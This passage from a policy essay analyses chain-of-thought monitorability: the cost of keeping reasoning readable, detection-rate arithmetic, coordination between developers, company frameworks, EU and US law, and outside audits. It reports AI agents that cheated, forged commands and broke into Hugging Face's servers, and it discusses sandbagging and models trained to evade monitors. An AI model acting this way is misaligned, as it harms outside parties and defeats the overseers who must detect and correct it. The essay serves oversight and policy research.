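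Readable reasoning didn't prevent the attack either. The agents wrote openly about cheating from July 8, but Hugging Face didn't cut off their access until July 13. A chain of thought can only help stop an attack if a monitor reads it in time and someone acts on the warning. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how well the safeguards had worked, so METR's report can't establish why nobody stopped the agents earlier.

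The incident is therefore much stronger evidence that readable reasoning helps developers investigate incidents than that it helps prevent them. Investigations are likely to remain necessary, since Winter lists several other incidents from 2026, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department, and a breakout in which Google's Gemini hacked several companies.

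### What a developer pays

A developer can preserve monitorability by leaving the chain of thought out of the reward, which sacrifices some capability, or by running a smaller model that reasons for longer, which takes more computation. This sacrifice of capability or computation is called the monitorability tax. Guan and colleagues found that switching to a smaller model that reasons for longer often lowers capability only slightly and makes monitorability much higher.

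For two options of equal capability, one can write the tax as

tax = (cost of the more monitorable option ÷ cost of the other) − 1

Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per 1,000 tokens and solves a task in 1,000 tokens. A smaller model uses 4 units per 1,000 tokens but needs 4,000 tokens for the same task. The large model uses 10 units in total and the smaller one uses 16, so the monitorability tax is 60%. If the smaller model needed only 2,500 tokens, it would also use 10 units, and there would be no tax.

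Longer reasoning also raises the cost of monitoring, because the monitor has more text to read. TNW reports that OpenAI puts the compute cost of monitoring its own systems at 20%. If monitoring the large model in the example cost 20% extra, or 2 units, and this cost rose in proportion to the length of the reasoning, monitoring the small model would cost 8 units. The totals would then be 12 units for the large model and 24 for the small one, a tax of 100%. In practice, the monitoring cost would probably rise less, since monitors also read files and commands, which don't necessarily get longer.

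A developer doesn't have to bear this extra computing cost in every deployment. Guan and colleagues point out that developers can choose how long a model reasons when they deploy it. A company could use the more monitorable option only for agents that can change important systems. If these agents accounted for 5% of its computing costs, doubling their cost would raise the total by 5%. The risk is that serious misbehaviour could occur in the less monitorable deployments, as when agents on a routine evaluation attacked an outside company.

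A developer working at the frontier may have no smaller model to switch to. It would then have to give up capability instead, which could be a much larger sacrifice.

The tax is also harder to calculate for an architecture than for a longer chain of thought. A developer that rejects recurrent depth has to estimate how well a model it never built would have performed. Small test models can help, but engineers may disagree about how much of the gain would carry over to a large one.

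### Fewer incidents or a better monitor

Suppose Model A misbehaves 100 times in a million tasks and its monitor catches 95% of those cases. Model B is less monitorable, so its monitor catches only 85%.

| Model | Cases of misbehaviour | Share caught | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| B, misbehaving as often as A | 100 | 85% | 15 |
| B, misbehaving less often | 30 | 85% | 4.5 |

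If the models misbehave equally often, B leaves three times as many cases undetected as A. But if B misbehaves only 30 times, it leaves slightly fewer undetected. With these detection rates, B leaves no more cases undetected than A if it misbehaves no more than a third as often. This is the argument for releasing a better aligned but less monitorable model, and OpenAI makes the same kind of argument for Astra.

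The table also gives a rough way to decide whether the tax is worth paying. Suppose a million tasks cost $1 million with B and, because of a 60% tax, $1.6 million with A. If the two misbehave equally often, choosing A costs an extra $600,000 and prevents ten missed cases, which is $60,000 per case. That would be well worth paying if a typical missed case were an intrusion into another company, but not if it were a skipped test in a draft program. If B misbehaves only 30 times, the extra money doesn't reduce the number of missed cases.

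The weak point is the figure of 30. Developers usually can't observe how often a model misbehaves in real use. They count what the monitor flags and adjust for what they think it misses. In the last row, the monitor would flag 25.5 cases on average. The same number of flags could mean very different things:

| Share of B's misbehaviour the monitor really catches | True number of cases | Cases missed |
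|---|---|---|
| 85% | 30 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 51 | 25.5 |
| 25.5% | 100 | 74.5 |

In the bottom row, B behaves no better than A but writes less about its misbehaviour, and the developer mistakes this for an improvement.

On OpenAI's staff coding tasks, the monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. If it caught 95% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, it missed about four cases. A modest drop in detection, from 95% for Sol to below 90% for Astra, would mean that the monitor missed more cases for Astra, even though Astra had fewer than half as many flags.

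Developers therefore need evidence of good behaviour that doesn't depend on reading the reasoning, such as checks on whether a model touched a forbidden file or attacked an off-limits target. Such evidence is easier to get for common misbehaviour than for rare. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves fewer than 30 times in a million tasks, a developer would need about 100,000 representative tasks with no misbehaviour. Developers can also plant known cases of misbehaviour in transcripts and see how many the monitor finds, although a model's own misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the planted kind.

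Counting only missed cases also undervalues the caught ones, which the developer can study and try to fix the causes of before it trains the next model. It gets 95 such cases with A but only about 25 with B, which behaves better. Those 25 may be enough if they are similar to the cases the monitor misses, but missed cases are unlikely to be a random sample.

### Whether another kind of monitoring could take over

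Developers would have little reason to sacrifice anything for readable reasoning if other monitors could catch the same misbehaviour. As the evidence on faithfulness showed, a monitor can often do its job without a full account of the model's computation. This weakens the argument for abandoning written reasoning on the grounds that it was never the model's real computation. Guan and colleagues add that every other kind of evidence is partial too. A list of actions leaves out why the model took them, and the numbers in one layer of a network leave out what happens in the others. A developer who rejected chains of thought for being incomplete would have to reject the alternatives for the same reason.

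Monitoring actions has the advantage of not depending on how a model writes, and it worked better on Astra than on Sol. But it rarely helps against deliberate underperformance, and the fake commands in the Hugging Face incident show that agents may tamper with this evidence too. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability was generally quite low when monitors saw only actions or very short chains of thought. They doubt that developers could reliably use future systems safely under those conditions unless monitors improve greatly.

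Activation probes, which read the network's internal numbers, are the more promising substitute because a model that stops writing out its reasoning still has to compute. OpenAI staff disagreed publicly in September about how far to rely on such methods. Joshua Achiam argued that chains of thought were always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that any strategy requiring them to stay legible would eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this was no reason to break them early, while they were still useful and nothing could replace them. A third employee, who posts as roon, predicted that methods based on a network's internals would match or beat CoT monitoring within a year. Greenblatt thought this could come true only because chains of thought had lost their value, which would be discouraging.

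Achiam is probably right about the long run, given the trend in silent reasoning, but that doesn't settle what a developer should do with the next model. Even if readable reasoning lasts only two more years, it can help researchers build its replacement in that time, for example by letting them find cases of misbehaviour to use in training and testing probes.

Developers can also test whether a substitute for readable reasoning works. Guan and colleagues designed their evaluations so that the monitor can receive any kind of evidence, including the model's internal activations. A developer that says its activation probes make up for less readable reasoning could run the same evaluations with the probes and publish the results.

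For now, probes are more convincing as an addition to CoT monitoring than as a replacement. Suppose a CoT monitor misses 15% of misbehaviour and a probe misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4.5%. If the probe also misses everything the CoT monitor misses, the combined miss rate stays at 15%. The developer has to measure this overlap, because it can't be calculated from the two separate miss rates. Korbak and colleagues similarly recommend investing in CoT monitoring alongside other safety methods.

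### Objections to measuring it at all

One objection to the evaluation itself is that it could discourage developers from supervising a model's reasoning, even though that supervision might make the model behave better. This is a good argument against banning such training, but it also makes evaluation more useful, because someone has to find out whether the improvement in behaviour outweighs the loss in detection. The example of A and B shows how to compare the two. The developer should measure the improvement by what the model does, because the training may have made the monitor worse at detecting misbehaviour.

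A good score could also be misleading if a model can change its reasoning when it knows about a monitor, as OpenAI warned in March. A developer that would have been cautious without a score might then trust the monitor too much.

The best response is to treat low and high scores differently. Once the developer has ruled out errors in the test, a low score is usually a good reason to rely less on the chain of thought, because a model trying to seem safe has no obvious reason to look hard to monitor. A high score is reassuring only if the model also has little control over its reasoning or rarely recognizes a test. The Hugging Face transcripts are helpful because the agents in them weren't following instructions to misbehave, and they left their reasoning alone while trying to forge almost everything else. But the transcripts predate Astra, which writes less in some tests when it knows about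 a monitor.

Developers also worry about trade secrets. Achiam warned that disclosing technical methods helps other developers catch up at the frontier, and raw chains of thought may reveal how a company trains its models. The Hugging Face investigation suggests a workable compromise. The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, and they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details about resets and computing budgets, but METR says none of the redactions mattered to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

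A monitorability score reveals much less than an excerpt of the model's reasoning. Publishing no-CoT capability results may still be a problem, since a competitor could infer from an unusually large jump that a new architecture works. A developer could show such results to an outside evaluator first and publish them later, though a delay of several months would make them much less useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the model. None of this requires publishing raw reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum refrains from recommending public disclosure so that developers don't come under pressure to clean the reasoning up.

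The last and most fundamental objection is that if models become less monitorable simply because they become more capable, measuring the decline won't reverse it. This is largely right when the purpose of testing is to find the cause, because a developer that already knew capability was responsible would gain little from training expensive comparison models to confirm it.

But the developer would still have to decide what to do with the model. It could keep the model away from systems where an undetected mistake would be disastrous, require human approval for more actions, or delay release until its other monitors improve. Guan and colleagues regard a decline in monitorability as a critical warning that developers should start relying less on chains of thought. Without a measurement, developers might learn of the decline from an incident. Micah Carroll of OpenAI adds that the same amount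 of remaining misalignment becomes more dangerous as models grow more capable, so a detection rate adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next.

### Why one developer may give up what all of them need

Preserving monitorability may be worthwhile for society even if it isn't for the company that does it. Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe this as a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Models that don't reason in human language might perform about as well at lower cost. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each developer may fear that competitors will overtake it if it does so.

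Suppose there are six developers, and each would lose 10 units of value by keeping its model monitorable. Each developer that does so lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry, which is worth 3 units to each of the six. A developer that acts alone loses 10 and gains 3, so it ends up 7 worse off. If all six do it, each loses 10 and gains 18, so each ends up 8 better off. But a developer that drops out while the other five continue gains 15 and loses nothing. Each developer is therefore tempted to drop out, although all six would be worse off if they all did.

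The result depends on the size of the tax. Suppose the public also gains 12 each time a developer keeps its model monitorable, bringing the total benefit to 30.

| Tax per developer | Without coordination | What could preserve monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Each developer keeps it out of self-interest | Good measurements may be enough |
| 3 to 18 | Each drops it, and all are worse off | An agreement between developers |
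| 18 to 30 | Developers drop it even as a group | A law, or a treaty if foreign rivals would benefit |
| Above 30 | Dropping it is the better choice | Nothing, unless someone can reduce the tax |

The numbers are invented, but they follow the IAPS report's main idea that the right mechanism depends on how the cost to developers compares with the benefit to society. Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, and outline ways to verify compliance with each.

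Verification matters because a false belief about a competitor can start a race as easily as a true one, as Pachocki feared when the first reports about Astra appeared. Published evaluations can help prevent this by showing companies that their competitors are still preserving monitorability. But the scores would have to be credible, and companies are unlikely to trust scores that their competitors report about themselves.

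Companies have some private reasons to keep their models monitorable, since their own staff rely on those models. Carroll also expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, which would give them a commercial reason to improve it. The tax may therefore be lower than it looks from the computing bill. But this self-interest covers only harm to the company itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers as well as OpenAI's own, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI trained or monitored them.

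Nobody has a good estimate of the tax for a frontier model, so Delaney and colleagues also recommend three steps that make sense whether the tax is large or small. Developers should improve monitorability evaluations and publish the results in system cards. Governments should develop ways to verify compliance with any policy they later adopt. Outside researchers should work on ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to preserve the present ones fail. The evaluations would also help to estimate the tax, and so to judge whether stronger measures are justified.

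### What the companies have agreed since September

After the news about Astra, several OpenAI researchers called for all the leading companies to make a shared commitment. Jasmine Wang wanted a standard that would rule out reasoning in internal numbers, and Korbak, who was still at OpenAI, hoped developers would jointly commit never to train a frontier model that reasons that way.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing broader cooperation through an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that proposed a body similar to the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Industry leaders also said in September that AI development needed to slow down. But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found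 rare agreement on safety*, point to competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a joint document at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It sets out a four-point plan centred on independent audits and strong internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The plan is voluntary, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a step towards an industry that regulates itself.

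The plan now has deadlines. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

An auditor with enough access could check whether a company's graders read its models' reasoning, or whether a new architecture allows much more computation that doesn't appear in the chain of thought. Whether auditors will check these things depends on what the companies ask them to examine. News coverage up to early December doesn't mention a joint pledge on monitorability, though a less publicised one may exist. The January control standards could include one, if the companies can agree on how much they are willing to give up to preserve monitorability.

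## Whether the evaluation belongs in safety frameworks and law

The companies' September plan and almost everything else they do about monitorability are voluntary. Putting the evaluation in a developer's safety framework would make the scores part of the decision to release a model, but the developer could still rewrite the framework unless a law prevented it.

### What the developers have committed to

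OpenAI became the first developer to report, as part of a normal release, how much the chain of thought adds to monitoring when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. Its promise to keep publishing scores holds only while chain-of-thought monitorability "remains an important layer" of its safety strategy, as Guan and colleagues put it. OpenAI decides when that is no longer true, so the promise could lapse just when outsiders most want the scores.

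The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, so a bad monitorability score is more likely to stop a release through the safety cases that OpenAI described in November. OpenAI reviews a model before its staff start using it and again before release, and it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. If monitorability falls far enough, the argument for release should fail, but OpenAI hasn't published the level at which that happens.

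Anthropic's system cards report how often monitors catch its models in SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, two tests of covert sabotage. For SHADE-Arena, they give results with and without access to the reasoning. They also include a score for unfaithful thinking, which Davies and Bearman say improves in more powerful models. Anthropic's risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy also cover training mistakes, including the leaks of reasoning to graders. Anthropic reportedly aims to keep those leaks below 0.1%, which is a rare numerical target for a training practice that affects monitorability, but the target doesn't limit how far monitorability itself may fall.

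Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to the subject. One of its capability levels covers stealth and situational awareness, which a model would need to evade oversight. If a model reaches that level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it or using it internally in high-risk ways. Google bases that judgement partly on how well its safeguards work, including monitoring. It could therefore reject a less monitorable model, but it could also accept one if it judged the model very unlikely to misbehave.

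Google's framework can miss the effects of training choices on monitorability. Google assesses dangerous capabilities before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. If Google added a length penalty that made the model's reasoning less revealing but left its abilities unchanged, the framework wouldn't require a new assessment, even though the safeguards might work less well.

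Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on loss of control. Davies and Bearman quote its finding that Argon's monitorability is "more challenging compared to past models", although the chain of thought is still legible and informative. After adjusting for length, Google found that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Developer | Where it publishes results | Link to development decisions | Whether a bad result can stop a release |
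|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | System cards, conditionally | Studies of particular cases, such as accidental grading | Through a safety case, with no published limit |
| Anthropic | System cards and risk reports | A target for keeping reasoning away from graders | Through its overall judgement of risk, with no published limit |
| Google | Model safety reports | No published rule | Through its judgement of remaining risk, with no published limit |

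Davies and Bearman didn't audit Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. xAI's August 2025 risk framework did set a threshold for a related property, honesty. It made deployment conditional on a model lying less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. But MASK tests what a model tells people, and a model can be honest with people and still write uninformative reasoning. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights, so anyone can read the complete chains of thought and run OpenAI's published tests. This gives outsiders more access than the American companies do, but only after release, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has to measure anything first.

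### Five things to disclose

Davies and Bearman want to make such reports comparable. In the ICML version of the proposal, Davies and Oliver Guest asked for outside access to the reasoning and for four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. The November update adds access to details of the architecture and combines both kinds of access into a fifth indicator. Each indicator corresponds to a condition that must hold for CoT monitoring to work.

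| Indicator | What has to be true | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | The model needs its chain of thought for complex reasoning | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | People can read it | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | It reflects the model's computation | Results from several kinds of test |
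| Detection | A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor |
| Uplift | The reasoning adds something to the actions | Results for action-only, CoT-only and full-context monitors |

Researchers need several tests for faithfulness because it can fail in different ways. A model may invent reasons for an answer it has already reached, which hint tests can detect. It may use the reasoning text only as room for computation that the words don't describe, so researchers alter the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse. It may also hide information in its word choice, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning should lower its performance.

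Davies and Guest started with 21 possible indicators and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how informative it was and whether an outsider could verify it. They consulted about ten researchers, then generally chose the best indicator for each condition. The scores are rough because only 1 and 5 are defined on the scale. Naturalness scored 18 out of 25 and uplift scored 16.

This method favoured measuring how monitorable a model is over measuring what made it so. Davies and Bearman explain that outsiders often can't verify the causes, and that developers are much less likely to reveal details of their training. This makes the proposal easier to adopt, but it mostly leaves out the effects of particular training decisions. Faithfulness is a partial exception, because developers would report it before and after post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. A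 drop would show that something in post-training had reduced faithfulness, but not which reward or dataset was responsible.

The audit covers disclosures up to mid-October 2026. No developer provides the full set, but at least one has reported on each indicator, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting them all is feasible. That conclusion is somewhat generous, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind got full marks only for uplift and partial marks for everything else. A partial mark can mean that the developer tested only one kind of task, or published summaries instead of raw data. Even on uplift, the three use different tasks and metrics, so a reader can't tell whose chains of thought help monitors most.

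Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will discourage declines in monitorability by putting a company's reputation at risk. They take Astra as evidence that a company's reputation can suffer, since OpenAI's report attracted heavy criticism and a letter from Senator Chris Van Hollen. But OpenAI released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman accept that the risk to reputation may not be enough to discourage companies.

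### What a binding rule would have to specify

A rule that could stop a release needs a metric, and the choice of monitor alone could determine whether a model passes. On sabotage, Astra would look alarming to a regulator whose monitor saw only its chain of thought, and nearly harmless to one whose monitor also saw its actions. The rule would also have to specify whether a good average can make up for one very bad category.

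Missing scores need their own rule. Guan and colleagues don't report a result if too few questions qualify, or if a test of the model's output contains fewer than three cases of the behaviour in question. Counting a missing score as a pass would reward developers for running tests too small to produce one, but counting it as a failure could let a regulator block a model because the behaviour was too rare to score.

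A rule would need a threshold and a baseline as well as a metric. For the baseline, a developer could compare the new model with its predecessor, with a model from some fixed year, or with a matched model trained without the change in question. A rule meant to test particular training decisions would need the matched comparison, even though it is expensive.

The rule would also have to apply before staff use if it was meant to protect the developer's own systems.

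If a model fails the evaluation, a regulator could ban its release, keep it away from critical systems, require human approval for some of its actions, or make the developer go back to an earlier version. Regulators may be reluctant to find that a model has failed if the only penalty is a ban.

A rule that covers only models would not have helped in the largest incident so far. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its CoT monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. The agents' reasoning was readable, but the monitor wasn't on. So a rule would also have to require developers to use their monitors, including during internal tests.

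### Three rules applied to one model

Suppose a company's current model scores 0.80 on g-mean² with a full-context monitor, and the model it wants to release scores 0.72, each with a standard error of 0.03. The new model's monitor catches 97% of sabotage and 10% of deliberate underperformance.

| Rule | Result for the new model |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: at least 0.70 | Passes |
| No regression: at most 0.05 below the predecessor | Fails, if nobody allows for chance |
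| Safety case: an argument for each serious danger | Holds for sabotage, fails for underperformance |

A fixed threshold is easy to apply, and a company can plan for it years ahead. But the new model passes even though its monitor misses nine in ten cases of deliberate underperformance. A threshold can also be too lenient to have any effect, as xAI's probably was when it allowed a model to lie up to half the time. The fixed threshold would have to rise as models became more capable.

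The no-regression rule does pick up the decline, but it is very sensitive to chance. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.042

which gives a 95% margin of about 0.083. The measured fall of 0.08 is just inside it. If the regulator has to show that monitorability fell, the company can therefore release the model. If the company has to show that it fell by no more than 0.05, even a model that scored exactly the same as its predecessor would fail, because the margin is wider than the allowance. The company would need nearly three times as many test cases to have a fair chance of passing.

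Putting the burden of proof on the company gives it an incentive to run a large test. If the burden is on the regulator and the company designs the test, the company can cut the number of cases to a quarter, which doubles the margin of error and hides a fall of 0.16. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind propose something similar for architecture. As Davies and Bearman summarise the proposal, developers would have to show that any departure from chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't make the model harder to monitor.

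A no-regression rule can also penalize companies whose earlier models were more monitorable. If the rule tolerates small drops, a company whose last model scored 0.55 could release one that scores 0.54, while a company whose new model scores 0.72 could not release it if its last model had scored much higher. If greater capability itself lowers monitorability, the rule might eventually block every stronger model, whatever its developer did.

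In a safety case, the company would have to make a separate argument about each serious danger, using the two claims Schulz proposes. For sabotage, it would show that the new model can't do the work without its chain of thought, and that monitors catch the reasoning even when the model tries to evade them. In these tests, Schulz would give the model every aid a prompt can provide, including a description of the monitor and specific strategies for evading it, because a deployed model will probably come across research papers that describe such strategies.

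The new model can underperform without showing it in its chain of thought, so CoT monitoring can't support that part of the argument. The company could fine-tune the model to bring out any hidden ability, or treat it as if it had reached the next danger level and add the safeguards for that level. It would then probably release the model with conditions. This kind of argument fits the evidence better than a single number does, but somebody has to judge whether it is good enough, and in a voluntary system that person works for the company that wrote it.

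A regulator could also combine the rules by requiring a full safety case after a low score or a large fall, without automatically blocking the model. Google already uses numbers in much this way for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches one of Google's "alert thresholds", the company looks more closely and draws up a response plan.

### What the law requires now

European law comes closest to addressing monitorability directly. As TNW pointed out when Astra came out, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the developer's report on monitorability becomes a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The code's safety and security chapter requires companies that sign it to submit a model report by the time they put a model on the market. The report must outline the model's architecture and training, explain how the company assessed and reduced systemic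 risks, and justify the decision to release the model.

The report must also cover changes that affect how well safeguards work, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought becoming less legible to people. So a signatory that measured a decline like Astra's would have good reason to think it must report the decline. However, the code doesn't specify a test or a limit. Legibility is also narrower than monitorability, though the wording about safeguards is broad enough to cover both. The full report goes to regulators, and the public may see only a summary.

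Signing is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act, but they can choose another way of showing that they do.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The framework must cover the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight. A developer could hardly address that risk without considering whether its monitors work, but the law doesn't require it to measure monitorability or compare training choices.

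SB 53 blurs the line between frameworks and law, because a developer that breaks a promise in its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI or Anthropic wrote a monitorability limit into its framework, California could enforce it without passing a new law. The drawback is that a precise promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. Much therefore depends on how strictly California interprets these frameworks, and in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI governance well beyond California.

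The Act also requires developers to report certain safety incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Developers can report only the deception they detect, so if their models become harder to monitor, they may file fewer reports, and the regulator could take the drop as a sign that the models are safer.

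New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature originally passed would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition might have given regulators grounds to block the release of an unmonitorable model, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

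### Accountability and evidence

Opaque AI systems are also a problem for the courts. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability. They describe the Hugging Face attack in criminal-law terms, as a conspiracy.

The law often treats the same act differently depending on what the person knew and intended. For the Hugging Face agents, nearly all the evidence of knowledge and intent came from their chains of thought. An AI agent can't stand trial, so the practical issue is what its developer knew or should have discovered. The Hugging Face agents wrote about cheating for days before anyone stopped them, and a court might well consider that relevant. A developer could more easily claim it had no warning if its agents' reasoning were unreadable.

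Developers have a reason to dislike readable reasoning apart from capability or computing costs, because the record can become evidence against the company that kept it. A rule that preserved monitorability but let developers delete the transcripts would do little for accountability.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, identifies that weakness in the state laws, which require developers to report safety incidents but not to investigate them in any particular way or keep particular evidence. A duty to keep raw chains of thought for some period would be easier to write than a monitorability threshold, because it wouldn't require agreement on a metric. The storage would also be cheap. If each of the 1,300 transcripts in METR's investigation ran to three million tokens, at about four bytes a token, they would take up about 16 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Keeping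 the reasoning of every customer's agent would take much more storage and raise privacy problems, so a duty might begin with internal agents and incidents.

### Outside checks on training

System cards and regulatory filings don't let outsiders see how a developer trained its model. In July 2026 Apollo Research argued, in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, that outside assessment of training runs should become a standard part of frontier AI safety. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in the idea, but its research also gives a reason for it. Later that month Apollo reported that visible misbehaviour was dropping in frontier models while reinforcement learning made them more inclined to pursue whatever they believed their grader rewarded. A test of the finished model might detect the drop in misbehaviour but miss this growing inclination.

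Besides checking what graders read, an assessor inside a company could compare saved versions of a model and look at unpublished results from the company's small experiments. These checks could connect a fall in monitorability to a decision.

Since the autumn, some outsiders have had access that might allow this. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR and two interpretability organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

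Architectural details are the most sensitive to disclose. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share them with evaluators if they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such information leaks easily. Google may let outsiders read raw reasoning if that access is proportionate to what they need to establish.

Redwood Research would go further than these agreements by having outside experts see unredacted results, check the company's description of them and run their own experiments about every six months. The experts might also do this whenever a new method let a near-frontier model do far more computation without writing it out. Davies and Bearman suggest repeating their audit with this kind of access, through either embedded evaluators or an independent verification body.

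Embedded evaluators have a weaker position than bank examiners, whose authority comes from law. A company chooses its evaluators, agrees the scope with them and can end the arrangement. A statute could guarantee access and let the evaluators choose the tests, which would avoid most of the difficulties with thresholds. This would require enough qualified people who don't depend on the companies for work, but the same few organisations appear in most of the agreements so far.

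### The case against codifying it now

Critics of a law can argue that the science is immature. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Under a no-regression rule, the apparent decline in OpenAI's mistaken sandbagging result might have forced the company to abandon a harmless training run. The corrected method gives no score for the later part of that run, and a statute might not have allowed for a missing score.

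That is a strong argument against a numerical limit, but a much weaker one against a duty to measure and report. OpenAI found its error, published the correction and rescored its older models, and a reporting duty could require all of that. Waiting also has a downside, because developers may keep the architectures they are choosing now for several generations.

To avoid making bad metrics permanent, Davies and Bearman specify what developers should disclose and let them choose the method. The researchers they consulted asked for this flexibility. But it conflicts with their complaint that developers are hard to compare without standard methods, and it lets each company choose the test on which it looks best. One compromise would be to let developers use their own tests, have an outside body run one common set on every model, and require a company that changes its method to rescore its previous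 model with the new method.

A law would also make developers more tempted to game the evaluation, since a good score could be worth months of sales. Reporting several indicators helps a little, because excellent faithfulness scores would look odd alongside a monitor that misses everything. Redwood's stress tests are harder to game. Testers first tell the model to do something harmful without getting caught, then look for the most effective prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to get better at avoiding detection. The fine-tuning is partly a precaution against a model that pretends to be bad at evasion.

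But enough training against a monitor lets a model evade it completely, as Schulz notes, so no model could pass the hardest version of the test. The rule would have to specify how much training the test allows, and researchers don't yet know how to compare that amount with the pressure on a model during its development.

A law that required readable reasoning could lock developers into an old method after a better one had arrived. Korbak and colleagues took this objection most seriously when they kept their recommendations loose. Google DeepMind is already preparing for the loss of CoT monitorability, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. It expects to rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards that would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm.

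Safety frameworks are easier to update than laws. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its own since May 2024, seven to nine months apart. But a company can weaken its framework as quickly as it can improve it. The EU tries to get the benefits of both by putting the general duty in the AI Act and the details in a code that officials can revise without new legislation.

Lawmakers could also define the duty without mentioning chains of thought. UK AISI defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other available evidence. Under such a rule, a developer could replace readable reasoning with activation probes if it first showed, on the same tests, that the probes detect what the reasoning used to reveal.
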